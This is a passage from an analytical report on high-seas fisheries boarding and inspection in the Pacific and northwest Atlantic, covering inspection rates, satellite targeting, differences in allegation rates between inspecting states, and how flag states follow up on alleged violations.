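Weather can prevent a boarding at the last moment. Japanese officers in the North Pacific conducted one of their 15 inspections in 2025 by radio because conditions ruled out a boarding. In the Antarctic, Argentina put inspectors on the icebreaker *Almirante Irízar*, but extreme weather kept them from boarding any vessels. They questioned the crews of four fishing vessels by radio and checked the answers against CCAMLR's records. The United Kingdom has offered to work with other members on standard procedures for radio inspections. These are safer and cheaper than boardings, but an officer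 on the radio cannot open a hold or measure a net. WCPFC's *HSBI event cancelled or boarding refused* also lists mechanical failure and health and safety concerns as legitimate reasons to cancel.

Inspections are probably limited most by ship time. Registers of patrol ships overstate how many are available, because most of the ships on them are busy elsewhere. North Pacific members had 84 ships on their register in early 2026 but had deployed only nine the previous year. The Canadian Coast Guard (2026), for example, scheduled the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier* to leave Dutch Harbor, Alaska, on 16 July for icebreaking, science support and fuel deliveries in the western Arctic.

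NAFO's members spent 349 patrol-days in the regulated area in 2024 and made 115 inspections, or one every three patrol-days. The *Midgett* also averaged one every three days, and the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier* about one every two. These rates are surprisingly close, given how different the two oceans are. The northwest Atlantic therefore probably has better coverage mainly because NAFO's members devote so much ship time to so few fishing vessels, rather than because their inspectors work faster.

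In the western and central Pacific, inspecting each of the 2,098 vessels once a year would take roughly 6,300 patrol-days at a similar rate of three patrol-days per inspection. That would require about 17 ships on patrol every day of the year, plus others to cover repairs, crew changes and the voyage out. Even the northwest Atlantic had no patrol ship on 119 days in 2024, almost a third of the year, according to NAFO.

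The financial cost is harder to establish because neither Canada nor the United States gave a price for the 2026 patrol in its announcements. Canada pays for its part in Operation North Pacific Guard from the Pacific Salmon Strategy Initiative, which received 412.9 million Canadian dollars over five years, but that sum covers an entire programme to restore wild salmon. Each inspection costs as much as running a large coastguard ship, with its crew and fuel, for two or three days, plus the cost of aircraft and the inspectors' pay.

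### Choosing targets by satellite

Because they can carry out so few inspections, governments increasingly decide which vessels to inspect before the patrol ship arrives. WCPFC traces the change to the pandemic, when members could not board many vessels and relied more on tracking data and aircraft. Members now combine several sources, including the tracking units that report to the commission and the AIS transponders that many ships carry, which broadcast a ship's identity and position to other ships and to satellites. Services such as Starboard Maritime Intelligence and Global Fishing Watch help analysts combine these data and look for unusual behaviour. An analyst might notice that a longliner stopped transmitting near a closed area, or that it spent a night alongside a refrigerated carrier without reporting a transfer of fish.

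The patrol can then head for that longliner instead of looking for the nearest vessel. WCPFC describes boarding as a way to verify or investigate risks that other surveillance has already identified. Patrols in the North Pacific are starting to work this way too. Four of the five members that inspected there in 2025 asked for the commission's tracking data to plan their patrols. The commission has also built a map of transfers between vessels, which should become more useful because members have had to report all transfers online since April 2026.

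Targeting suspicious vessels can lower inspection totals without weakening enforcement. A patrol ship that spends three days reaching one suspicious vessel will make fewer inspections than if it had boarded the three nearest ones, but it may have done more to enforce the rules. WCPFC has suggested that its members consider how new methods affect the interpretation of trends. Targeting also means that the inspected vessels are not a random sample of the fleet, so the share found breaking the rules cannot be applied to the rest without adjustment.

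The odds of inspection may therefore be much higher than the 4 per cent average for a vessel with strange gaps in its track, and lower for one with an orderly track. But satellites are better at showing where a vessel went and which vessels it met than what its crew did with the catch. A longliner could report its position accurately all year while its crew cut the fins off sharks, and nothing in its track would make it a higher priority for inspection.

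## What do inspectors find?

Inspectors alleged at least one violation in 43 per cent of boardings in the western and central Pacific between 2008 and early 2026, and in 35 per cent of inspections in the North Pacific between 2018 and 2025. Many of these allegations concern lettering on the vessel or entries in a logbook, and fewer concern fish or sharks that the crew should not have taken. The rates also vary widely between inspecting states. In the western and central Pacific, Canadian and Australian officers allege a violation in about three of every four boardings and American officers in fewer than one in three, while South Korean officers have never alleged one.

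### How many inspections end in an allegation

Of the 1,510 boardings that WCPFC lists for the western and central Pacific, inspectors alleged no violation in 859, an ordinary violation in 518 and a serious one in 133. Longliners accounted for 94 per cent of the boardings, and inspectors alleged a violation in 44 per cent of those. They alleged violations less often on purse seiners (eight of 31) and fish carriers (seven of 25), but these numbers are too small to show that such vessels are better run.

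In the North Pacific, NPFC reports allegations in 79 of 228 inspections, 24 of them serious. The share of inspections with allegations fell from 64 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent (ten of 66) in 2025. NPFC puts the word "violations" in quotation marks and explains that it means potential non-compliance.

Governments often announce the number of violations instead, which can exceed the number of inspections. Canada's 2026 patrol reported 52 potential violations from 30 inspections, but some vessels may have had none and others several. In NPFC's area, ten inspections in 2025 produced 21 alleged violations, compared with 13 from 11 inspections a year earlier. Part of the increase came from crews freezing small mackerel in trays with small sardines and recording the whole tray as sardine. Inspectors cited this practice under the rules for mackerel, for sardines and for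 transfers between vessels.

### Paint, paperwork and fish

NPFC publishes the most detailed breakdown by type. The table groups its categories.

| Subject of the alleged violation | 2018–2025 | 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel markings and registration | 45 | 5 |
| Catch records and misreporting | 25 | 6 |
| Prohibited catch or gear, catch limits and closures | 16 | 3 |
| Refusing or obstructing an inspection | 14 | 1 |
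| Satellite tracking units | 9 | 2 |
| Transfers of fish between vessels | 7 | 1 |
| Fishing licences | 6 | 1 |
| Waste thrown overboard | 5 | 2 |
| Other | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 21 |

Markings make up a third of the total, and most of the recent cases are minor. All five in 2025 concerned painting specifications, such as the width of the letters in a call sign. NPFC's *2024 High Seas Boarding and Inspection Overview* (2025) lists a call sign in the wrong order, a call-sign board turned by 90 degrees, and gaps between letters narrower than a sixth of the letters' height. In another case, the vessel did not match its photograph in the register. The flag state said an official ashore had uploaded a picture of a different vessel.

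Patrol aircraft identify a vessel by its markings, so a crew that covers them can fish without anyone knowing which vessel to report. The schemes therefore treat intentional concealment of markings as a serious violation, even though it does not harm fish stocks directly.

Catch records are harder to classify. A master who writes "squid" without naming the species makes a paperwork mistake, but if the whole fleet does the same, scientists cannot tell how much of each species it is taking. Recording mackerel as sardine is more serious because it understates the mackerel catch. Such entries may be careless or deliberate, and the published summaries rarely give enough detail to show which.

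Only 16 of the 134 allegations, about one in eight, directly concern what the crew caught or how they caught it. They include keeping salmon, removing sharks' fins, exceeding a catch limit and fishing for saury after the closure date. Adding the six licence cases raises the share to about one in six.

WCPFC charts its case files by theme, including seabirds, sharks, turtles, tracking and catch reporting, but prints no totals. It also lists problems that members have described but may never lead to a case file. According to this list, tori lines were "regularly non-compliant and rarely used", and some longliners had no de-hookers for releasing turtles. Crews had stored shark carcasses and fins in ways that broke the rules and hampered inspections, and inspectors suspected that some vessels under-reported their catch. The commission does not quantify any of these problems, and its report from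 the year before lists the same eight items in almost the same words, so it is unclear from the list whether anything has changed. Still, the list suggests that the official figures understate problems with seabird gear, which affect animals more than incorrectly sized vessel markings do.

Canada's patrols have found more of the serious violations. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Operation North Pacific Guard wraps up unprecedented four-nation patrol of the Pacific* (2025) reports 39 potential violations from 41 inspections that year, including illegal dolphin catches, misreporting, obstruction and destruction of evidence. Shark finning was the most prominent, according to North Shore News' *North Pacific patrol finds dolphin harvesting and shark finning*. The 2026 patrol again reported shark finning and misreporting, along with prohibited shark gear and several failures to use seabird protection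 while setting lines, according to National Fisherman. The announcements don't count violations by type, so it is unclear how many of the 52 potential violations were as serious as these.

In CTV News' *Shark finning, dolphin harpooning reported after Canadian crackdown on high seas*, Sean Wheeler, who heads international enforcement at the Canadian fisheries department, described findings ranging from administrative faults to shark finning. He said crews who harpoon dolphins use them as shark bait, and his department was looking into one or two cases from 2026. The patrol also documented excessive working hours, too little rest, unhygienic conditions and inadequate sleeping areas on some vessels. Poor labour conditions are among the findings that may not lead to a WCPFC case file, so the violation rates are probably a poor measure of how crews live.

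### Results by inspecting state

The table shows how often each member's inspectors made an allegation in the western and central Pacific. The last column counts only boardings with a serious allegation.

| Inspecting member | Boardings, 2008 to early 2026 | Any alleged violation | Serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 66 | 77% | 20% |
| Australia | 77 | 77% | 14% |
| Japan | 20 | 65% | 0% |
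| New Zealand | 173 | 60% | 4% |
| France | 516 | 43% | 2% |
| Cook Islands | 35 | 31% | 0% |
| United States | 606 | 31% | 15% |
| South Korea | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese Taipei | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,510 | 43% | 9% |

The overall figure of 43 per cent therefore depends heavily on which states carried out the boardings. If Canada had made the 606 American boardings and kept its own rate, the total would be well over half. The differences also persist beyond the scheme's early years. Between WCPFC's 2025 and 2026 reports, Australia's totals for boardings and for boardings with an alleged violation both grew by nine.

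The North Pacific shows a similar split. In 2025 Japanese officers made allegations in six of 15 inspections and Canadian officers in four of 23. Chinese, Russian and South Korean officers made none in a combined 28 inspections. If they had been inspecting similar vessels and reporting violations at the combined Japanese and Canadian rate of 26 per cent, the chance of 28 clean inspections would be about one in 5,000. Each country's record is weaker evidence on its own. South Korea's five clean inspections could easily be luck, with a chance of about one in five. The chance is about one in 20 for China's ten and one in 50 for Russia's 13.

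### Why the results differ

Inspectors from different states board different vessels, which explains some of the variation in their results. WCPFC's charts show that South Korea's 14 boardings were of vessels from Fiji, Japan, Panama and South Korea itself. Inspectors of all nationalities have alleged violations in only 8 per cent of boardings of South Korean vessels and one of nine boardings of Panamanian ones. If most of the 14 boardings were of vessels from these two fleets, it is unsurprising that South Korea's inspectors alleged no violations.

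The flags of the boarded vessels alone do not explain Canada's results. Canadian officers boarded only Taiwanese and Japanese vessels under this scheme. On average, 51 per cent of boardings of Taiwanese vessels and 35 per cent of boardings of Japanese vessels result in an alleged violation. Even if all 66 of Canada's boardings had been of Taiwanese vessels, about 34 would be expected to result in an alleged violation, but Canada reported 51. Its officers could have chosen particularly suspicious vessels within those fleets.

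In the North Pacific, flags explain even less, because the teams mostly inspected Chinese vessels, which received 22 of Canada's 23 inspections in 2025, ten of Japan's 15, 11 of Russia's 13 and four of South Korea's five. The teams may still have met different types of vessel, or the same types at different points in the season.

The rate of alleged violations also depends on the type of fishery. Canadian officers alleged violations in 17 per cent of their North Pacific inspections in 2025, compared with 77 per cent of their boardings under the tuna scheme. Canada's annual patrol works in both areas, so many of the same officers probably carried out both sets of inspections. They have much more to check on a tuna longliner, with its tori lines, line weights and de-hookers, than on a purse seiner catching sardines, so even a strict inspector can have a low rate of allegations.

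Inspections presumably also vary in thoroughness, but outsiders can hardly measure this. The published tables would count a four-hour search of the freezers and a quick look at the licence as one inspection each. During the 2026 patrol, the Canadian ship reported 1.7 potential violations per inspection. In the same operation, the US Coast Guard reported three from eight boardings by its cutter *Midgett*, or about 0.4 per boarding. The comparison is only suggestive, because eight boardings are very few and the two ships may have met quite different vessels.

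Inspectors also disagree about what to call a violation. The North Pacific's online system lets them select no violations, violations or serious violations. In 2024, one inspector wrote that the call sign on the upper deck was blocked but selected "No Violations". On another vessel that year, inspectors found cardboard boxes completely covering the deck marking and reported a serious violation. Inspectors reported no violations in 2024 when a logbook listed only "squid", but cited the same fault as misreporting in 2025. In another report, the inspector selected "No Violations" but wrote "Potential violation" in the space for details, because the vessel had no garbage on board and no record of unloading any.

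NPFC said such remarks left it unsure how to report the results. The remarks became less common in 2025, but reports that members e-mailed instead of uploading, apparently 20 of the 66, still lacked the outcome. For those reports, the commission has to work out from the inspector's comments whether the vessel passed.

Even a clear allegation may depend on a definition. Inspectors cited two vessels in 2024 because their small boats had no call signs. The flag state replied that these were rescue boats, which would never take part in fishing and so needed no marking. Inspectors who agreed would have reported no violations on either vessel.

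Different thresholds for reporting violations probably explain much of the gap between the United States and the other strict inspectors in the western and central Pacific. American officers alleged a serious violation in almost half of the boardings where they alleged any violation, while French officers did so in 4 per cent. The rates of serious violations are fairly close for the United States, Australia and Canada, at 15, 14 and 20 per cent of all boardings. American officers may well see the same small faults as Canadian officers but let the master correct them without reporting them. French and New Zealand officers, by contrast, alleged many violations but few serious ones.

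Leniency is the most awkward explanation to test. Six of China's ten North Pacific inspections in 2025 were of Chinese vessels, and officials have a reason not to embarrass their own fleet. That motive cannot explain Russia's results, since Russia mostly inspected foreign vessels. Japan also fishes in these waters and had the highest rate of the five, so not all states with fishing fleets go easy on one another. In the tables, a lenient inspection looks much the same as a hasty one, but two teams could settle the matter by inspecting the same vessel a few days apart and comparing reports.

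Targets can explain South Korea's clean record in the tuna fishery, and thresholds can explain much of the American record there. Neither explains the Russian and Chinese results in the North Pacific well, so less searching or a greater reluctance to report seems likely in those cases, although two more seasons of data could change that conclusion.

These differences also distort comparisons between fleets. Inspectors alleged violations in 51 per cent of boardings of Taiwanese vessels and 40 per cent of Chinese ones. Under the tuna scheme, Canada has boarded Taiwanese vessels but no Chinese ones. Removing its boardings would lower the Taiwanese figure to 48 per cent at the least, so some of the gap comes from differences in who inspected them.

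### Has compliance improved?

The latest rise in the share of clean inspections, which NPFC describes as part of a three-year upward trend, came from a change in which states inspected. Canada and Japan together made allegations in seven of 27 inspections in 2024 and ten of 38 in 2025, or 26 per cent in both years. The overall rate fell from 21 to 15 per cent because Russia and South Korea started inspecting, China continued, and none of the three made any allegations. The United States, which had made allegations in four of its 17 inspections in 2024, made no inspections in 2025.

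The allegation rate does seem to have fallen before that. American officers made 32 of the 36 inspections in 2021, and 23 of the 36 led to allegations. At least 19 of the 32 American inspections (59 per cent) must therefore have led to allegations, compared with 24 per cent in 2024. Some of the earlier allegations were that vessels had refused to admit inspectors, and there were no such allegations in 2024 or 2025. The rest of the decline could be because vessels followed the rules better or because American officers became less strict.

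A fleet can also acquire more violations without changing its behaviour, because the rules change. Canada has used its patrols' findings to press for new measures on shark finning, salmon, pollution and catch reporting, according to National Fisherman. Once such a measure takes effect, inspectors can record as a violation conduct that they could previously only describe. In 2024, most North Pacific inspections took place before that year's new measures entered into force on 24 July.

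In the western and central Pacific, WCPFC also reports fewer alleged violations per inspection in 2020 and 2025. It attributes the low rate during the pandemic partly to shorter and narrower inspections, which teams adopted from 2020 to 2022 to protect themselves and the crews. It offers two possible explanations for the recent decline without choosing between them. Inspectors may now concentrate on particular risks and check fewer rules, vessels may be complying better, or both.

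Late reporting may be a third reason. In its 2025 report, WCPFC named 2020 and 2024 as the years with unusually few allegations, but a year later it named 2020 and 2025. The newest year may look clean partly because some of its reports have not arrived. Between the two reports, the cumulative total of boardings grew by 97 and the total with an alleged violation grew by 44, or 45 per cent of the increase, slightly above the long-run average. Some of the 97 are probably late reports from earlier years, so these figures do not disprove the decline, but they are a reason to wait before concluding that the fleet's behaviour has improved.

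### Why these rates do not describe the fleet

Because patrols look for suspicious vessels, they probably find violations more often than random boardings would. Suppose 100 vessels in a fleet of 1,000 look suspicious, and 60 per cent of those are breaking a rule, compared with 20 per cent of the other 900. The violation rate for the whole fleet is then 24 per cent. If a patrol boards 40 suspicious vessels and ten ordinary ones and detects every violation, it will find them on about 26 of the 50, or 52 per cent, which is more than twice the fleet's rate.

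Other effects push the figure down. Inspectors miss some violations, and masters may tidy up before the boarding party arrives. Wheeler told CTV News that some captains know Canada is coming and have made an effort to comply. Enforcement is partly meant to have this effect, but a captain who sets up the tori line properly because a patrol is nearby may not do so after it leaves. Nobody has measured how far these biases offset each other, so it is unclear whether fleet-wide compliance is better or worse than the boardings suggest.

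Better targeting should raise the share of inspections that find violations if nothing else changes. The recent fall in that share in the western and central Pacific would therefore be quite encouraging if inspectors were still checking as many rules as before, but WCPFC does not know whether they are.

The small number of boardings for some fleets adds to the uncertainty. Inspectors made allegations in 13 of 20 boardings of Philippine vessels (65 per cent), the highest rate of any fleet with at least ten boardings. If they had made allegations in four fewer boardings, the rate would have been 45 per cent.

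### What a boarding can verify

Inspectors can verify what is on the vessel the day they board. They can measure a tori line, read the licence, check that the tracking unit is in a tamper-proof case, and open the freezers to see whether trays labelled as sardine contain mackerel. They can also inspect the crew's sleeping quarters, but to check working hours they depend on records and what the crew will tell them.

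Inspectors have much more trouble detecting violations from earlier in the trip. Fish that the crew threw back a week earlier leave no trace in the hold. Several of the North Pacific allegations from 2024 exist only because a master volunteered the information. One master said he had caught saury after the fishery closed. Another said his crew had released the smaller saury, although the rules required them to keep the whole catch. Inspectors also inferred from the second master's remarks that the vessel had dumped ash from burnt plastic.

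Inspectors sometimes find that something is missing but cannot tell where it went. WCPFC's list includes vessels with no incinerator and very little garbage on board. The crew probably threw their garbage into the sea, but they could have handed it to a carrier vessel, and an inspector cannot tell which from the deck.

Aircraft fill part of this gap because they can watch crews that don't expect a visit. CTV News describes video from Canada's 2026 flights that shows crews throwing finned sharks overboard. Inspectors who boarded the next day might have found the fins, but they could not have filmed the act. The flights flagged 21 potential violations, down from 51 in 2025, although they checked almost as many vessels. Over the same year, violations per inspection at sea nearly doubled. Flights and boardings detect different things, so we can't infer much about one trend from the other.

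A boarding is a poor check on a season's total catch or a national quota, because the hold contains only what the crew has not yet landed or transferred, and the quota covers many vessels. A mismatch between the hold and the logbook can have several causes. If the logbook lists more fish than the hold contains, the guide reproduced in Australia's *Information paper on the Voluntary High Seas Boarding and Inspection Guidelines* (2026) recommends looking for a hidden compartment or an undeclared transfer to another vessel. If the hold contains more than the logbook lists, the vessel may have received fish from elsewhere or under-reported its own catch.

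China's *Suggested changes to Voluntary HSBI Regional Guides on DNA Sampling* (2025) says that vessels often keep fish from earlier trips because prices are low or the port has no reliable power for cold storage. An inspector who compares the whole hold with the current trip's log would then find more fish than the log records, even if the log is accurate. This is a fair point, though inspectors could also ask to see the earlier logs. The guide's list of explanations does not mention fish kept from earlier trips.

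Inspectors' weight estimates are in dispute. China's *DNA Sampling, Weight Estimation during HSB&I, and Updating the Standardized Multi-language Questionnaire* (2024) reports that inspectors' estimate for one Chinese tuna vessel differed greatly from the weight later unloaded. China gives neither figure, so nobody else can judge the size of the error. In another case, inspectors concluded from DNA tests that a Chinese vessel may have misreported its tuna species and under-reported its catch. The master said the samples came from bloody ice, not from fish. China added that fishers cannot be expected to tell two tuna species apart by eye if trained inspectors cannot. However, the crew handles each fish fresh, while the inspector may see it only frozen, which weakens China's argument.

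China asked for inspectors' estimates to be compared with landed weights over at least five years to establish an average error. It also asked how large a discrepancy must be to count as "significant". The guide that members later adopted still uses "significant" without giving a number, and it contains no error rate. A flag state can check an estimate only by weighing the catch in port, and by then the master may have transferred some of it to a carrier vessel.

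## What do flag states do when a violation is reported?

When inspectors allege a violation, the flag state investigates and decides whether to impose a penalty. In the western and central Pacific, flag states eventually close most of the cases other members bring to them. But in mid-2026, 98 alleged violations from boardings between 2021 and 2025 were still open, and flag states had not responded to 39 of them. Outsiders can rarely see what penalty followed, if any. Inspectors report only about 1.7 per cent of the region's vessels to their flag states each year, so penalties would have to be very heavy to deter violations on their own.

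### From the inspection report to a case file

In the western and central Pacific, Article 25(2) of the commission's convention requires a member to "investigate fully" an alleged violation by one of its vessels if another member asks it to and supplies the relevant information. The flag state must send that member and the commission a progress report within two months that includes any action it has taken or proposes to take. It must report the outcome when it finishes, but the convention sets no deadline for finishing. A flag state has a separate deadline of three working days to respond to a serious violation.

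The commission has tracked these requests in its online Compliance Case File System since April 2016. Some come from boardings, and others from patrol aircraft, port inspections or satellite tracking. The system also holds a much larger group of cases based on reports by observers on fishing vessels. Each case has a status, defined in WCPFC's guide to the system.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New case | The flag state has not yet responded |
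| Investigation in progress | The flag state has replied that it is investigating |
| No infraction | The flag state reviewed the evidence, or interpreted the rule, and found no violation |
| Infraction – no sanction | The flag state found a violation but reported no further action |
| Infraction – warning | The flag state gave a verbal or written warning |
| Infraction – sanction | The flag state imposed a penalty or was considering one |

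The last category is broader than its name suggests. It includes penalties that the flag state is only considering, so some of these cases may end without a penalty. It also groups small fines with the loss of a fishing licence, so a flag state could have most of its cases in this category and still be quite lenient.

### One boarding, several cases

In March 2022, the commission switched from one case file per boarding to one per alleged violation, which can change the apparent mix of outcomes as well as the number of files.

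Suppose inspectors board a longliner and allege that its tori line is too short, its logbook is incomplete and its call sign is badly painted. The flag state warns the master about the logbook and rejects the other two allegations. The system now records one warning and two findings of no infraction. The old method would have recorded the whole boarding as a single case, probably as a warning. Ten such boardings would then produce ten warnings under either method, but the new one would also show 20 findings of no infraction. The flag state would appear to have become much more lenient even though it had treated every vessel the same way.

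The change also affects open cases. If the flag state takes three years to investigate that longliner, its delay now counts three times, so the 98 open cases may come from far fewer than 98 boardings.

The date the old method ended is also unclear. In its 2025 boarding report, WCPFC says that violations have appeared as individual cases since March 2022, but also that one file could cover several violations until March 2024. The 2026 report gives only the earlier date. Counting boardings by their most severe outcome would avoid the problem, but the commission does not publish outcomes that way.

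### How many cases are still open

In July 2026, WCPFC reported that 39 alleged violations from boardings between 2021 and 2025 were still new cases and 59 were under investigation. The most recent of these boardings had taken place about six months earlier, so unless the inspecting members sent their evidence very late, the flag states had missed the two-month deadline for a progress report in most of the 39 new cases.

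The commission does not report the total number of alleged violations over those five years, but its dashboard shows 461 inspections. If inspectors alleged violations in 43 per cent of them, which is the long-run rate, about 200 inspections led to at least one case. The 98 open cases would then be at most about half of the total, and probably well below half, because many boardings produce several cases.

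WCPFC's *Progress on CCFS Cases Older Than 24 Months* (2026) gives a broader and more encouraging figure: 21 per cent of all cases requested under Article 25(2) were open in August 2026. The figure covers cases from aircraft, ports and satellite tracking, and flag states have had years to close many of them. Most cases do eventually reach an outcome, but the figure does not show how quickly.

Some flag states take more than two years to investigate a reported violation. The 2026 boarding report lists investigations this old as a continuing problem, and a year earlier some alleged violations from as far back as 2021 were still under investigation. Yet WCPFC's *2025 Final Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) records that when the compliance committee met in September 2025, its programme for reviewing cases more than 104 weeks old had "no cases to review". The committee may have used a narrower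 definition of an outstanding case, but the compliance report does not explain the discrepancy.

### Why investigations stall

Boarding cases move faster than those based on observers' reports. About 67 per cent of observer cases were open in August 2026, roughly three times the share for member-requested cases. Timely evidence seems to be the main reason. The United States' *Proposed Improvements to the Compliance Case File System (CCFS)* (2025) notes that a member requesting an investigation generally has direct evidence from an inspection or surveillance, so the flag state can start work immediately. Such cases usually reach the system within weeks or months of the event, while observer cases take one to two years. Even then, the flag state often lacks the observer's full report.

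The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of boardings, because many observer cases may never have been strong enough to prosecute. These cases are general notices that something may have gone wrong, or records of a net set around a whale or a whale shark. Still, the comparison suggests that the rule requiring inspectors to report within three working days is worth enforcing.

In 2024 the commission introduced a status for investigations that flag states cannot complete. Members had decided in 2023 that old cases should not lapse automatically, and that a flag state should explain why it was giving up on a case. By August 2026 members had closed 1,393 cases with this status. The most common reason, in 510 cases, was that the national time limit for prosecution had passed. In 426 cases the vessel or its owner no longer existed, in 404 the master or crew had changed, and in 51 the vessel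 had changed flag.

These closures make the commission's progress look better than it is. Closed cases in the whole system rose by 822 between August 2025 and August 2026, but flag states had abandoned 581 of those investigations and completed only 241.

Flag states have not formally abandoned any case that came from a boarding, although some may have stopped work on boarding cases that they still list as open. All but one of the abandoned cases came from observers' data, and the other came from satellite tracking.

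Time limits could nonetheless become a problem for boarding cases that stay open for years. Eleven governments have told the commission how long they have to start proceedings over fisheries offences. The table summarises their answers, as reported in WCPFC's *Matters Related to the Issue of CCFS Cases Older Than 24 Months* (2025).

| Flag state | Time limit for fisheries offences |
|---|---|
| Philippines | One year for minor offences, four to 12 years for those with longer prison terms |
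| Spain | One year for minor violations, two for serious and three for very serious ones |
| New Zealand | One or two years, depending on the maximum fine |
| Marshall Islands | Two years |
| Australia | Usually one year for minor offences, two for some others, none for serious ones |
| Japan | Three years for most fisheries crimes, including falsifying a logbook |
| Chinese Taipei | Three years for administrative penalties, ten for criminal offences |
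| South Korea | Five years for most offences |
| United States | Five years |
| Canada | Five years for less serious offences, none for the most serious |
| Papua New Guinea | None |

The commission starts treating a case as old after two years. By then, it may be too late to prosecute a minor offence in Spain or the Philippines, but a Taiwanese owner could still be fined for another year and an American owner for another three. The risk of punishment for the same violation could therefore differ greatly between flag states, even if their governments were equally willing to prosecute.

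China is missing from the table. Inspectors have boarded its vessels more often than any others except Taiwan's, but it had not told the commission its time limits by August 2026. Vanuatu and Fiji had not done so either, and inspectors have boarded vessels from each country more than 50 times.

A case can also go unresolved because the vessel changes flag. The former flag state may no longer be able to reach the owner, particularly if the owner was a company that has since dissolved, and the case-file system has no structured way to alert the new flag state. The United States says a significant portion of its unresolved cases involve both reflagging and an owner who has disappeared. It wants the system to give the new flag state access to the evidence so that the two governments can continue the investigation together.

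The American paper also proposes automatic reminders. Flag states would update each case at least once a year, and the commission's staff would aim to check a completed investigation within 90 days. These targets would be recommendations, with no penalty for missing them. They might help a government that has lost track of a case, but would do little about one that is deliberately stalling.

### Why cases end without a penalty

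A flag state may find no infraction because the evidence is weak or because it reads the rule differently. The Chinese master who blamed bloody ice for a DNA result disputed the evidence, while the North Pacific dispute over call signs on rescue boats was about what the rule covered.

Both kinds of objection can be legitimate. Inspectors have only a few hours aboard, often without a common language, and their report is one government's accusation against another country's vessel. A flag state whose investigations never cleared anyone would also be suspect. But the inspecting member needs to know why a case was dismissed so that it can challenge a weak dismissal and collect better evidence next time.

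Flag states often do not supply those reasons. The compliance committee found in 2025 that some Article 25(2) cases had ended with no infraction, but that the members who had requested the investigations were not receiving the full reports that WCPFC says flag states must send. The committee "encouraged" flag states to provide them, which is a mild response given that, without the reports, inspectors cannot tell whether a flag state investigated carefully or cleared the vessel as a favour to its owner.

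A flag state will also find it hard to fine a master for breaking a regional rule that it has not made part of its own law. According to the committee's 2025 review, Nicaragua and Ecuador had still not shown that they had put the rules on vessel markings and dumping plastic into effect, and Nicaragua and the Philippines had not shown this for the rules on large driftnets. The Philippines had closed a similar gap on shark finning as of August 2023, and the United States had closed one on manta and devil rays two months earlier. The review does not link these gaps to individual boardings, and inspectors rarely board vessels from Nicaragua or Ecuador. However, inspectors have alleged violations in most of their few boardings of Philippine vessels, so gaps in Philippine law could matter in practice.

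### Who can check the flag state's answer?

Only members with a direct interest in a case can see its documents. The commission publishes charts of how boarding cases ended, by year and by subject, but not by flag state. They show that some seabird cases ended in warnings, but a reader cannot tell whether Japan issues more of these warnings than Vanuatu. The fuller table of flag states' responses is restricted, and WCPFC listed it as "SECURE" among the papers for the committee's September 2026 meeting.

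The committee reviews members' compliance in closed session, although some members have asked for open sessions. According to another WCPFC guide, one purpose of this review is to assess what flag states do about alleged violations. But in 2025 the committee noted that it was not to use the summary tables of cases to assess compliance. Members can therefore see the overall pattern of responses, but they cannot use it to give a government a worse compliance assessment for dismissing nearly all its cases.

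Members have also paid little attention to how they carry out the boarding scheme. They did not formally review any of its obligations for reporting years between 2015 and 2023. For 2024, they reviewed only the duty to make vessels accept boarding. Five reviews of conduct in 2025 were listed for 2026.

There are good reasons to keep an open case confidential, since disclosure could harm an innocent owner or help a guilty one prepare a defence. These reasons are weaker once the case is closed. The commission could then publish the flag state, the rule broken and the penalty without naming the vessel, so that members would at least know whether their competitors were being punished for the same violations.

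### The North Pacific's missing replies

Members of the North Pacific Fisheries Commission must report each year on what they did about alleged violations, including any sanctions, according to a compliance report (NPFC, 2026). The commission also has an online page where a flag state can respond to an inspection report. In 2025, flag states sent all their replies by e-mail instead, and in at least one case, which concerned serious violations, the flag state did not copy in the commission's staff.

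According to the published figures, only one inspection in 2025 led to an allegation of serious violations. A Canadian team carried it out and alleged misreporting and obstruction. If the missing reply concerned this inspection, the flag state was probably China, because 22 of Canada's 23 inspections that year were of Chinese vessels. NPFC does not name the vessel or the flag state, or report an outcome, so the other members would not know whether Canada was told of a heavy fine or received only a brief denial.

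The e-mails also make the commission's statistics harder to interpret. NPFC says it sometimes updates the number and type of violations after an investigation, so if a flag state shows that an allegation was wrong, the commission may remove it from the total, but only if it learns of the result. The published total probably includes both allegations that were investigated and not overturned and allegations on which the commission never saw a reply.

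NPFC has set up a dedicated e-mail address for inspection reports and replies because some members prefer e-mail to the online page. This should help with lost messages. A flag state that wants to keep its reply private between the two governments can still leave the address out.

National Fisherman reports that officials also referred suspected violations from the 2026 Operation North Pacific Guard patrol confidentially to the flag states and the regional organizations. The governments that ran the patrol announced 52 potential violations within weeks, but any penalties will come later and probably with much less publicity.

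### Follow-up in the northwest Atlantic

NAFO is more open about follow-up. Its annual compliance review summarises each year's violations and what the flag states did about them, which is practical because there are few violations. In 2024, only six of 115 inspections at sea (about 5 per cent) led to allegations, and inspectors considered four of the six cases serious. NAFO counted seven alleged violations from those inspections, and eight vessels cited at sea or in port over the year.

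Flag states in NAFO can also check inspectors' findings soon after the boarding. NAFO requires port inspections for landings with a substantial amount of Greenland halibut from most of its area. In 2024, officials inspected 52 of the 53 trips that met this condition, including all 44 by EU vessels. If inspectors at sea suspect that a trawler has under-recorded its halibut, port inspectors will very probably check the catch when it is landed. The flag state then has a second set of evidence, which makes the estimate made at sea harder to dispute.

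Port inspections covered a smaller share of trips with cod from the Flemish Cap, a fishing ground east of the Grand Banks, at 37 of 43. Officials inspected only four of the eight Faroese and Greenlandic trips with this cod. At a committee meeting in 2026, the United States asked whether members could identify patterns in the violations and whether the rules or their enforcement needed to change, according to NAFO. Members can discuss this only because they can all see the list.

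This would be harder to copy in full in the western and central Pacific, which has about 55 times as many vessels and a much higher rate of allegations. But the fisheries commission there already records the outcome of every case, and publishing totals by flag state would take little extra work, so the obstacle to publishing them is political.

### Does the risk of a report deter violations?

In the western and central Pacific, inspectors board about 4 per cent of vessels a year and allege a violation in about 43 per cent of boardings. At those rates, inspectors allege violations against about 1.7 per cent of vessels a year, or roughly 36 of the 2,098 that fished in 2024. They allege serious violations in 9 per cent of boardings, which works out to about 0.35 per cent of vessels, or seven.

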